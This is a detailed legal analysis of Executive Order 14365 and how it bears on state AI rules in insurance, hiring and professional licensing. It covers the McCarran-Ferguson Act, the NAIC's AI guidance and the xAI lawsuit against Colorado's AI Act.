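# Executive Order 14365 and state rules on AI in insurance, employment and the professions

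## What the order says and which state laws it exempts

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which concerns state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). He told the Attorney General to challenge such laws in court, told other agencies to look for ways to withhold federal money from states that have them, and asked two advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override them. The order's text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), does not mention insurance, employment or professional licensing, either as targets or as exemptions. State rules in those fields stayed in force when Trump signed the order. How vulnerable they are depends on how broadly the order's general wording applies and on what courts let the agencies do under it.

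### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

Preemption means that valid federal law displaces a state law, under the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Congress may write into a statute that it overrides state rules (express preemption). Where a statute is silent, a court may still find that a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, which is a form of implied preemption. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers this the most likely preemption theory here in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Both kinds of preemption require an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress authorised an agency to make, and an executive order is neither. Baker Botts, another law firm, notes that Congress itself barred the states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, whereas the administration is seeking the same uniformity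 for AI through lawsuits and coordination inside the executive branch.

Somebody also has to raise preemption in court. According to Ropes & Gray, a company can plead preemption as a defence to a state enforcement action, or sue the responsible official beforehand if the threat of enforcement is credible. One state can sue another if it can show a concrete injury. The United States can sue a state directly, as it did over immigration laws in Texas and Iowa, or file in support of anyone else's case. Companies must keep obeying the state law until a court rules. IA Magazine, a trade magazine for insurance agents, says in *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* that the order gives the Justice Department no new powers and does not make state requirements easier to challenge.

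The administration's other main argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, and appeals largely because it needs no federal statute. Courts infer this rule from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce: states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it unduly. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which concerned an Arizona rule that local cantaloupes be packed in the state, the Supreme Court held that an even-handed law fails only if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court rejected a challenge to a Californian animal-welfare law that rested on the law's effects across a national market. Because state AI laws seldom favour local firms, Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, expects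 the best-known targets to survive, though a statute that burdened outside developers and spared local ones probably would not.

Courts used to be more willing to strike down state internet rules. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal court voided a New York statute on online adult content because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York and so had to change what everyone saw. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, argues that this reasoning no longer holds because platforms can now vary their products by state. The main recent case it relies on is a 2025 Supreme Court ruling on age checks for pornography sites. That was a free-speech case, so applying it to commerce is the essay's own inference, though a reasonable one.

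### What came before

Congress twice declined to preempt state AI laws in 2025. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill. Lawmakers later left similar language out of the annual defence bill. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) cites that second failure as the reason for the turn to executive action.

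A draft of the order leaked on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025) reported that it already contained the plan to withhold broadband money. Senator Ted Cruz had tried something similar in the budget bill. The signed version is nearly the same in substance, but Bullock found that the White House had cut an attack on SB 53, California's transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, and added references to child safety.

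### The three complaints

Section 1 of the order sets out the administration's case against state laws, arguing first that they create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that start-ups in particular struggle to follow. The numbers give this argument some support. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), counts over 1,000 state AI bills. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Republican congressmen Gabe Evans (2026) and Nick Langworthy put the number enacted in 2025 at 145, almost 50 per cent more than the year before. They also quote Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's AI Act and then called for a federal law to supersede it, arguing that a patchwork would leave consumers worse off. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, in *President Trump's AI National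 Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, responds that few laws have been enacted compared with the number of bills proposed. Even if the patchwork is as burdensome as the administration thinks, that is a reason for Congress to act, since under *Ross* differences among state laws do not in themselves make those laws unconstitutional.

The order complains of "ideological bias" and gives only one example, Colorado's Act. According to the order, a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. If a model accurately predicts job performance or insurance losses but its average predictions differ between groups, a firm that is liable for disparate impact (disproportionate harm to a protected group, intended or not) has a reason to make the predictions more equal, even if they become less accurate. Bullock replies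 that Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so the Act could require a false output only if some other valid law already did. That reading of the statute seems right, but firms would still face the same pressure from disparate-impact law. The administration's real objection would then be to that law, which is much older than AI and matters a great deal to employers.

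The last charge is that states regulate beyond their borders. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety duties on AI developers, is the best example. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York state", and Evans and Langworthy object that this turns New York into a national regulator. A developer that trains one model for the whole country cannot easily carry out a pre-release safety procedure for New York alone, so the strictest state sets the rule for everyone. The argument is weaker when the regulated act is more local. A hiring decision in Denver, a car insurance policy in Ohio and a therapist's licence in Illinois each fall within one state, and a firm can follow that state's rule there without changing what it does elsewhere.

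### What sections 3 to 8 require

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline | Legal ground in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up a Task Force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 (30 days) | Interstate commerce; existing federal regulations; "otherwise unlawful" |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish a list of onerous AI laws and of laws to refer to the Task Force | 11 March 2026 (90 days) | 47 U.S.C. 902(b) |
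| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds | 11 March 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)-(f) |
| 5(b) | All executive agencies | Decide whether discretionary grants can carry conditions about state AI laws | None | None |
| 6 | Chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a preemptive federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | None |
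| 7 | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | 15 U.S.C. 45 |
| 8 | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto; Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | Draft a preemptive law for Congress | None | None |

The Attorney General met the section 3 deadline one day early, with a memo of 9 January. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) makes the Attorney General or a designee the chair and the Associate Attorney General the vice chair, with members from the Solicitor General's office, the Civil Division and elsewhere in the department. It repeats the order's grounds for suing but shortens "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment" to "otherwise unlawful". The shorter phrase is safer because, as Ropes & Gray point out, the Attorney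 General's judgment cannot preempt anything. The ground based on "existing Federal regulations" is also weak while so few federal rules on AI exist. Bullock adds that companies with a good claim of that kind could have sued themselves, and that none, as far as he knew in December 2025, had done so against the most prominent state laws.

The order lets the Task Force challenge any state AI law at odds with federal policy, "including, if appropriate" those on the Commerce list. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's Act in spring 2026, when no list existed. Baker Botts describes a stricter sequence, in which Commerce refers a law, the Justice Department sues and a court grants an injunction.

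The section 4 list doesn't directly change anyone's legal duties, but much else depends on it. It must at least identify state laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and those that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Secretary of Commerce can decide which other laws to list, and may also praise state laws that promote innovation. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce and the FTC both missed the 11 March deadline.

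Under section 5(a), a state on the list loses its non-deployment funds, the money left over from the $42.45 billion BEAD broadband programme after states have paid for building networks. These funds are estimated to total more than $21 billion. Section 5(b) covers all other discretionary grants. An agency could require a state not to enact a conflicting AI law or, if the state already has one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. Bullock considers section 5 the part most likely to affect state legislation, because a state short of money may drop a bill that no court would have struck down. A funding condition is lawful only if Congress has authorised it and it relates to the programme's purpose.

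Sections 6 and 7 each call for an agency to interpret an old statute as preempting state laws. The FCC regulates telecommunications services, and AI is not one, so even supporters of preemption doubt that the commission has the authority to preempt state AI laws. Its proceeding would concern disclosure about AI models, so it would more likely affect laws for developers, such as SB 53, than rules requiring employers to notify job applicants.

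The FTC's task is more relevant to the three fields. Its governing statute prohibits deceptive practices, which are roughly material claims or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The theory in section 7 is that a state law requiring a company to alter a truthful output forces the company to deceive, so the federal prohibition overrides the state law. Bullock could find no case in which the FTC had used the ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law, and notes that a company can avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing how it adjusted the output. The commission proposed a policy statement along the lines of section 7 in July 2026, but neither a policy statement nor the order can by itself preempt a state law.

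### The exemptions and what they bind

Section 8(b) names four kinds of state AI law that the recommendation to Congress "shall not propose preempting", provided the law is valid in other respects:

- laws that protect the safety of children;
- laws on data centres and other computing infrastructure for AI, with an exception for "generally applicable permitting reforms";
- laws on how state governments buy AI and use it themselves;
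- laws on "other topics as shall be determined".

Some state rules in the three fields could fit these exemptions. A state's limits on the software it uses to hire its own staff would come under procurement and use, and a ban on AI therapy for minors might count as child safety. Rules on a private employer's hiring tool or an insurer's pricing model are not exempt unless someone adds a topic under the last item, and the order does not specify who may do so.

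These exemptions apply only to the draft for Congress. Sections 3, 4 and 5 contain no such exemptions, so the Task Force could sue over a child-safety law, Commerce could put the law on its list, and the state that passed it could lose grants. Bullock and the Center for American Progress both read the text this way, and it is hard to read otherwise. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), writing the day after the signing in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, also found no explicit promise to leave child-safety laws alone.

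Officials have offered assurances outside the order's text. David Sacks, then the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, wrote in a post about child safety that preemption "would not apply to generally applicable state laws". The White House also said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). These statements are evidence of how the administration intends to use its discretion, but they are not binding. Colorado's legislators would also have described their own Act as protecting consumers.

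### "State AI law" and "onerous" in practice

The order does not define "State AI law" or "onerous." A "State AI law" could be a law that names AI as its subject, or any state law when it applies to an AI system. The order indicates only that "onerous" laws are those that conflict with a policy of minimal burden, including the two kinds of law that Commerce must list.

A regulator might use a general insurance statute that forbids unfairly discriminatory rates to reject prices from a predictive model. On the narrow reading, the statute falls outside the order because it does not mention AI, and Sacks's remark supports that reading. On the broad reading, the regulator has made the insurer change a model's output. It is hard to say whether that output was "truthful", because a forecast of losses can be accurate or inaccurate, but a premium is a decision about what to charge. Rules written specifically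 for insurers' use of AI are more exposed to the order. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Seeks to Establish a Federal Standard*, think Commerce could flag them as onerous, though the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 gives state insurance law unusual protection.

A bias-audit duty for hiring software is an AI law on either reading. Evans and Langworthy include New York City's Local Law 144, which makes employers assess their AI hiring tools for disparate impact, among the laws they want Commerce to name, "although a city ordinance". That distinction matters because the order refers only to state laws and its funding penalties fall on states. Reed Smith's *Practical impact of President Trump's new executive order curbing state AI laws* lists bias audits among the requirements that a successful order could reshape. But an audit measures a tool's results without requiring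 anyone to change them. If the employer must publish the findings, the better federal objection is that the law compels disclosure, which succeeds only if the duty violates the First Amendment or some other part of the Constitution.

The hardest case is a licensing law that never mentions AI. A statute that reserves the practice of law or medicine to licensed people can keep an AI product off the market, which is a far heavier burden than an audit. But it does not make a model alter a truthful answer, since it forbids anyone without a licence to give the answer, whether true or false. Such a law is onerous if judged by its burden, but its wording does not make it an AI law. The Commerce Department's list would show whether the administration goes by burden or wording, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that the department had not published it as of 22 June 2026.

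## Insurance rules and the federal law that protects them

State insurance rules have more protection from the order than state rules on employment or professional licensing. In the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, Congress told courts not to read general federal statutes as overriding state insurance law. Whether the Act protects a particular AI rule depends on what the rule regulates and which of the order's tools the administration uses against it.

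### How states regulate insurers' use of AI

Most of the state law that applies to an insurer's algorithm was written before the algorithm existed. States generally forbid premiums that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Unfair discrimination roughly means charging different prices to people who present the same risk. A company that sets prices with a machine-learning model must meet the same standard as one that uses a printed table. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*, attribute this position to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of chief state insurance regulators. According to the paper, existing law applies whether a person, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes the decision.

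The NAIC cannot make law, but it drafts texts that states can adopt. In December 2023 its members voted unanimously for a model bulletin on AI, which a state's commissioner can issue as guidance under existing statutes. It calls for each insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI systems, including documentation, testing and oversight of outside vendors. Its primary author, Kathleen Birrane, a former Maryland insurance commissioner now at the law firm DLA Piper, explains in *What Trump Order Limiting State AI Regs Means For Insurers* (2025) that the bulletin draws its authority from state laws on fairness, transparency and consumer protection in insurance. Crowell & Moring's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* reports that about 24 states have adopted it. The NAIC (2025) says "over half" but includes states with similar guidance of their own, which probably explains the difference.

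Colorado has gone further with a 2021 statute that directs its Division of Insurance to write rules for insurers that use external consumer data, such as credit scores or purchasing habits. Those insurers must test for unfair discrimination. The order criticises a different law, the Colorado AI Act, which covered many industries. When Colorado passed a new general AI law in 2026, the legislature left insurers out because the commissioner already regulated their use of AI, according to *NAIC summer 2026* (Ross, 2026). Texas's general AI law also leaves insurers to the state's insurance department.

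A few states have passed laws on a narrower problem, the use of AI to refuse medical care. The best known is California's SB 1120 of 2024, the Physicians Make Decisions Act. Birrane also cites an Illinois law of 2024 and a Maryland law of 2025. These laws concern utilisation review, in which a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. They require a suitably qualified health professional, rather than AI alone, to make certain denials. The order's complaint about "truthful outputs" applies poorly to these laws, because they restrict how an insurer may use a model's output without requiring the output to change.

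### What the McCarran-Ferguson Act provides

Until 1944, American courts did not treat insurance as interstate commerce, and the states regulated it almost alone. That year, in the antitrust case *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, the Supreme Court held that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce. According to *McCarran-Ferguson Act*, a reference article on federalism, the ruling threatened more than 75 years of state law, and members of Congress hurriedly introduced bills to restore the earlier position.

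The key provision is section 1012 of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2023). Under subsection (a), the business of insurance and everyone engaged in it "shall be subject to the laws of the several States" that regulate or tax that business. Subsection (b) bars courts from construing an Act of Congress "to invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance", unless the Act "specifically relates to the business of insurance".

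Lawyers call the effect reverse preemption, because a state law that regulates insurance prevails over a federal statute that does not specifically concern it.

Protection depends largely on the state law's purpose. A general AI law is not an insurance law just because insurers must obey it, so Colorado's 2021 statute has a much stronger claim to protection than the state's original AI Act had. An insurer's use of software to hire its own staff also falls outside the business of insurance. The model bulletin's status is less clear, because a commissioner's guidance is not itself a law that a state has "enacted". Its protection probably has to come from the rate and trade-practice statutes it is based on.

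### The order's tools against the Act

The Task Force's main constitutional argument, the dormant Commerce Clause, fails against a genuine insurance law. In *Prudential Ins. Co. v. Benjamin* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax of three per cent on premiums that out-of-state insurers collected there, although South Carolina companies paid no similar tax. Such discrimination would ordinarily be close to indefensible, but Congress had authorised it through the McCarran-Ferguson Act. Congress can lift the clause's restriction on states because it holds the power over interstate commerce. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026), a law firm's presentation, quotes a 1981 ruling in which the Court held that Congress had "removed all Commerce Clause limitations" on state insurance regulation and taxation. A testing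 rule that treats in-state and out-of-state insurers alike is therefore safe from a challenge under this clause.

Preemption by a general federal statute is more complicated because such statutes sometimes apply to insurers. In *Humana Inc. v. Forsyth* (1999), policyholders in Nevada had agreed to pay 20 per cent of their hospital charges while Humana paid the rest. California Healthline's *HUMANA* reports that the class action covered 84,000 people, who accused the company of negotiating secret discounts with a hospital and keeping the savings. They sued under RICO, a federal racketeering statute that allows triple damages and does not mention insurance. Humana argued that the McCarran-Ferguson Act barred the suit.

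The Court let the federal suit go ahead because it would not impair Nevada's regulation and complemented remedies the state already offered. According to *McCarran-Ferguson Act No Defense Against RICO*, the justices rejected both the view that the Act keeps general federal law out of insurance altogether and the view that federal law may enter whenever it does not directly conflict with a state rule.

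On that test, a federal AI statute that gave policyholders an extra right to sue would probably apply to insurers alongside state law. A general statute that stopped states from requiring bias tests would not, because it would supersede the state rule. Likewise, the disclosure standard that the FCC is to consider under the order could not displace a state's insurance rules, even if the commission had the authority to adopt it and insurers had to comply with it.

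Under a separate clause that Congress wrote for the Federal Trade Commission Act, the act applies to insurance only to the extent that state law does not regulate the business. The Supreme Court interpreted this clause in the states' favor in *FTC v. National Casualty Co.* (1958). The commission had ordered insurers to stop advertising health and accident policies in ways it found deceptive, and it argued that some states had only general prohibitions not yet developed in practice. The Court held that a prohibition backed by an enforcement scheme was sufficient regulation. State insurance codes prohibit unfair and deceptive practices, and the model bulletin is partly based on those rules. The FTC's theory that altering a truthful output deceives consumers therefore has little application in insurance, and Sullivan & Cromwell rates the risk from both the FTC and FCC directives as minimal.

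The main gap in the McCarran-Ferguson Act is that it does not protect state insurance rules from equal-protection suits. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, and Congress cannot waive that by statute. *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Ward* (1985) involved much the same kind of tax as *Prudential*. Alabama taxed out-of-state insurers more heavily than its own, and the Court held that favouring local companies over outside competitors was not a legitimate purpose under the Equal Protection Clause, and that the McCarran-Ferguson Act did not change this.

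In 2026 the Justice Department challenged Colorado's general AI Act on equal-protection grounds, based on race and sex. Sullivan & Cromwell warn that insurance rules with similar duties to prevent disparate impact could face the same challenge, though they say the case law is still developing. Colorado's 2021 statute looks the most exposed, since the model bulletin mostly concerns governance and SB 1120 draws no distinction by race or sex. Even in Colorado, a duty to measure differences between groups should be easier to defend than a duty to remove them, because measuring doesn't affect premiums until the insurer acts on the result.

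The Act does not obviously help states challenge funding conditions either. A state that loses a grant keeps its insurance law in force. A state that promises not to enforce its law in return for federal money could argue that the promise "impairs" the law, but it would have made that promise voluntarily. States have better arguments based on the limits on federal spending conditions, which have nothing to do with insurance.

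Congress can override state insurance rules by passing a statute that names insurance. Carlton Fields' *AI Executive Order Calls for Changes*, another law firm's analysis, adds that the reach of a new statute might still be unclear. States that adopted the model bulletin cited older laws that do not mention AI, so they could argue that a federal ban on state AI laws did not apply to those laws. Insurers might then have to follow two quite different regimes while courts decided which state rules still applied.

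### Whether the Act answers an executive order

Birrane maintains that the order is reverse preempted, as a general federal statute or regulation would be. Carlton Fields disagrees, because subsection (b) applies only to "an act of Congress" and an executive order is not one. The text supports Carlton Fields' reading. So does the U.S. Department of Justice's description of the provision in the *Humana* case as "a special rule of statutory construction", since a rule for reading statutes has no obvious application to an executive order.

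But this dispute has little practical effect. The order displaces no state law by itself, so there is no preemption for the Act to reverse, and subsection (b) applies to any statute an agency might use to displace an insurance rule. Birrane's practical conclusion, that the Act protects insurance rules from most of what the Task Force might try, holds on either view, except for equal-protection suits.

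The disagreement does matter when the administration puts pressure on a state without claiming to displace its law. Suppose the Commerce Department put Colorado's 2021 statute on its list of onerous AI laws and then withheld broadband money. If Birrane is right, Colorado could argue that the order has no effect on insurance and that the statute should not have been listed. If Carlton Fields is right, the McCarran-Ferguson Act gives Colorado no such argument, and the state would have to challenge the funding decision itself.

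### How regulators and insurers responded

In June 2025, months before Trump signed the order, the NAIC wrote to Senate leaders about the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, objecting mainly to its definitions. The ban would have covered any "automated decision system", a term that included scores and recommendations from statistical modelling or data analytics. Insurers use such methods in a great many ordinary spreadsheets, so the ban might have stopped regulators from checking rates "even when no actual 'artificial intelligence' is involved". On 4 December the NAIC (2025) repeated the argument to the leaders of both chambers of Congress.

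The NAIC argued in a footnote to both letters that state insurance laws would reverse preempt a general moratorium. This is slightly at odds with its warnings about lost oversight, since the worst of the damage would not occur if the footnote is correct. Its stronger point is that nobody would know for certain until courts ruled, and insurers might delay investments in the meantime. In both letters, it asked Congress to drop the moratorium or expressly exempt state regulation of AI in the business of insurance.

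In its statement of 16 December 2025, the NAIC applied much the same reasoning to the order. It expressed "deep concern" that the order could affect routine analytical tools and keep regulators from dealing with risks in pricing, underwriting and claims. It asked the administration to reconsider or at least affirm that states regulate AI in insurance. The fear of losing oversight is less persuasive here than it was for the moratorium, because the order does not prohibit regulators from doing anything, but the complaint about uncertainty is still persuasive.

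The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), whose members are state legislators who mostly sit on their states' insurance committees, reacted a day earlier. Its officers said they were "greatly disturbed", arguing that constituents wanted safeguards and that a gridlocked Congress was unlikely to provide them (NCOIL, 2025). They also predicted that the order would end up in court. In April 2026 NCOIL adopted its *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026), which relies on the McCarran-Ferguson Act and calls the order "constitutionally questionable". The resolution encourages states to keep legislating on insurers' use of AI, but also to harmonise their rules.

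Health insurers were more welcoming. Their trade association, America's Health Insurance Plans, said a consistent national framework would reduce costs and regulatory burden, according to Recamara's *Insurers and states split over Trump AI preemption order* (2025). The association wanted high-level rules focused on high-risk uses, with protection for proprietary information, and opposed broad third-party audits and private rights to sue. The main trade groups for life insurers and for property and casualty insurers did not respond to requests for comment. Earlier in 2025, an association of insurance agents had opposed the moratorium, citing the value of local regulators' expertise, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *PIA urges Senate to reject 10-Year moratorium on state AI regulation* (2025).

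Insurers have a reasonable complaint about fragmentation. Birrane, who defends state authority, concedes that a company selling a pricing model must take it through a separate review in every state where insurers use it. Reviewers ask different questions about training data, accuracy and bias, even though the underlying pricing laws are fairly uniform. She points out that states have dealt with such problems before under pressure from Congress. They adopted uniform licensing for insurance agents after Congress threatened to remove their authority over it, and they set up a joint commission to approve certain insurance products partly to prevent a federal charter for insurers. She thinks the order is most useful to commissioners as a warning to centralise their reviews.

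### What commissioners did in 2026

The NAIC expanded its work on AI despite the order. Its largest project was a standard set of questions for examining how insurers use AI, which it began testing in March 2026. Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues report in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* that California's addition brought the number of states in the pilot to twelve. The others were Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Participation was not limited to the administration's opponents, since Florida, Iowa and Louisiana have Republican governors.

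During the pilot the NAIC renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. It is neither a new law nor a certificate that an insurer can earn, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains, but a common way to gather evidence. Some states used it in examinations they had already planned and others sent it out as a separate questionnaire, according to the NAIC (2026). The document has four main parts:

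- Exhibit A asks what AI systems and models a company uses, including an inventory of models.
- Exhibit B covers the company's programme for governing them.
- Exhibit C asks about individual models, including their purpose, development, risks and limitations.
- Exhibit D asks what data the models rely on and lists race and ethnicity among the data types.

In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the pilot's scope had widened to include machine learning. The NAIC's revised *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summary gives generalised linear models as an example, a standard statistical method for setting insurance prices that many people would not call AI. Regulators may stop after Exhibit A if the answers give them no reason to continue. The wider scope is awkward for the NAIC, which had criticised Congress for defining AI so broadly that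 it covered routine analytics. The more ordinary pricing work commissioners examine as AI, the easier it becomes to describe ordinary rate regulation as a "State AI law".

The NAIC planned two rounds of public comment in the autumn and hoped to adopt a final version at its fall national meeting. It hoped to adopt a framework for outside vendors of data and models at the same meeting, initially covering pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance. Vendors would register with regulators, though the law firm Alston & Bird notes that the registry is not meant to be a licensing system. Insurers would remain responsible for checking the products they buy. The NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) record eleven comment letters. Critics objected that vendors would have to certify compliance they could not control, that confidentiality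 protections varied between states, and that registration was hardly voluntary if insurers could not freely use an unregistered vendor's model.

This framework may also be easier to challenge than the bulletin. A vendor could argue that it sells software and is not in the business of insurance. A state would answer that it is regulating how insurers set premiums. The state's argument seems better when the duty concerns a pricing model, but it weakens as the rules reach further into a vendor's general business. If a court agreed with the vendor, the rules would be open to challenge under the Commerce Clause and general federal statutes. The bulletin avoids this problem by making insurers answerable for their vendors.

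Some commissioners want a model law, which would give states a common statute to enact. Michael Conway, Colorado's commissioner, told Ross that if insurance regulators don't act, "somebody else will fill that void". He said insurers resisted the 2021 statute but were "exceptionally happy" to have it once the state attorney general sought broad powers over AI, because they could stay with a regulator they knew. California's insurance department is still gathering information. In November 2026 it began a survey of insurers and scheduled a public workshop for 15 December to help decide whether further safeguards are needed, as Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported.

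The NAIC has continued to oppose federal preemption of state insurance oversight, including in its March 2026 brief on AI. Its *Opposition to Discussion Draft to Make Improvements to Title V*, which responds to a draft financial privacy bill, supports leaving enforcement with state insurance authorities but rejects the draft's broad preemption of state privacy and security laws for insurers. The McCarran-Ferguson Act offers no defence against a bill that expressly overrides state law for the insurance sector.

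The NAIC also welcomed a January 2026 House bill that would abolish the Federal Insurance Office, a Treasury body that Congress created in 2010. NAIC's *'McCarran-Ferguson Restoration Act' Reaffirms State-Based Insurance Regulation* (2026) presents the bill as supporting the states' role as primary regulators. Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill with the same aim in August, and Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Restore State Authority Over Insurance* quotes Ted Cruz in support. Cruz tried in 2025 to tie broadband money to state AI laws, so his support for state insurance regulators suggests that even some of the strongest advocates of AI preemption in Congress might agree to exempt insurance.

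## Employment and professional rules

No equivalent of the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects state hiring rules, so challengers can use both general federal statutes and the dormant Commerce Clause against them. The best defence of these rules is that federal law has prohibited much the same discrimination for decades.

### What the hiring rules require

Illinois's HB 3773 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order. It prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions from recruitment to dismissal. Employers may not use zip codes as a proxy for such groups, and must tell workers when they use AI for these decisions.

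California's civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years. They do not have to test for bias, but if someone sues, a court can consider whether they did.

New York City's narrower Local Law 144 lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, but the law doesn't limit the difference between groups. Illinois puts more pressure on employers to change a tool because they can be liable for its results.

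Federal law has long imposed that kind of liability. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination. The Supreme Court read it to cover disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991. If a test disproportionately screens out a protected group, the employer must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused a less discriminatory alternative. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but rejected applicants can still sue.

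Title VII also leaves state discrimination law in place, except where a state requires or permits something that Title VII forbids. That clause does not stop another federal statute from preempting a state rule, so it protects state law much less than the McCarran-Ferguson Act does. Still, the clause makes it hard to argue that Congress objects to states holding employers liable for disparate impact.

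### The Colorado lawsuit

Colorado's SB 24-205, the AI Act that the order criticises by name, went further than any of these rules. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), developers of "high-risk" systems and the businesses deploying them had to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in hiring, lending, housing and other important decisions. The Act also required risk-management policies and impact assessments, and each violation could cost $20,000. Governor Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024. Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have to enforce it, called it "really problematic" the following year. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 without fixing it.

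Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. It argued that its chatbot Grok would count as high-risk because customers can use it for tasks such as screening résumés. It brought claims under the First Amendment and the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses. Its strongest evidence was that the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded differential treatment intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI could therefore argue that Colorado was choosing which discrimination to allow.

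The commerce claim was also stronger than it would be against most hiring rules, because the Act protected any Colorado resident. On xAI's reading, it would apply when a Dallas employer used a Californian tool to reject someone living in Denver.

On 24 April the Justice Department joined the case under a provision of the Civil Rights Act that lets the United States intervene in equal-protection cases of general public importance. The equal-protection claim falls under the order's catch-all ground for suing, "otherwise unlawful". The department extended the order's complaint about disparate-impact liability, arguing that firms would adjust their systems by group until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*). On this theory, Colorado was pushing firms into race-conscious treatment that the Constitution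 forbids the state itself to practise.

The argument has some support in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Supreme Court held that a city could not discard a promotion exam because of its racial results unless it had a strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact suit. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection. But the Court has not struck that law down, and in 2015 it accepted disparate-impact claims in housing. If Colorado's Act were unconstitutional simply for discouraging disparities, the disparate-impact rules in Title VII and Illinois law would be vulnerable too. A ruling based on the diversity exception would not affect those rules.

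The court has not ruled on any of these claims because the parties agreed to a pause. In their joint motion, which StateScoop (2026) quotes, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the Act or any replacement until he had finished writing rules. Magistrate Judge Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) made the pause binding on 27 April. It bars Weiser from even investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI must request that injunction within 28 days of the final rules. The pause covers SB 24-205 and any replacement from the same legislative session.

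Lawmakers introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit was not the only reason for it. On 17 March, before xAI sued, a state working group had proposed a narrower law based on transparency and notice, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) lists its main requirements:

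- developers must document their tools for the businesses that use them;
- those businesses must notify people and explain adverse outcomes;
- people can see and correct the personal data behind a decision;
- in some cases they can have a person review it.

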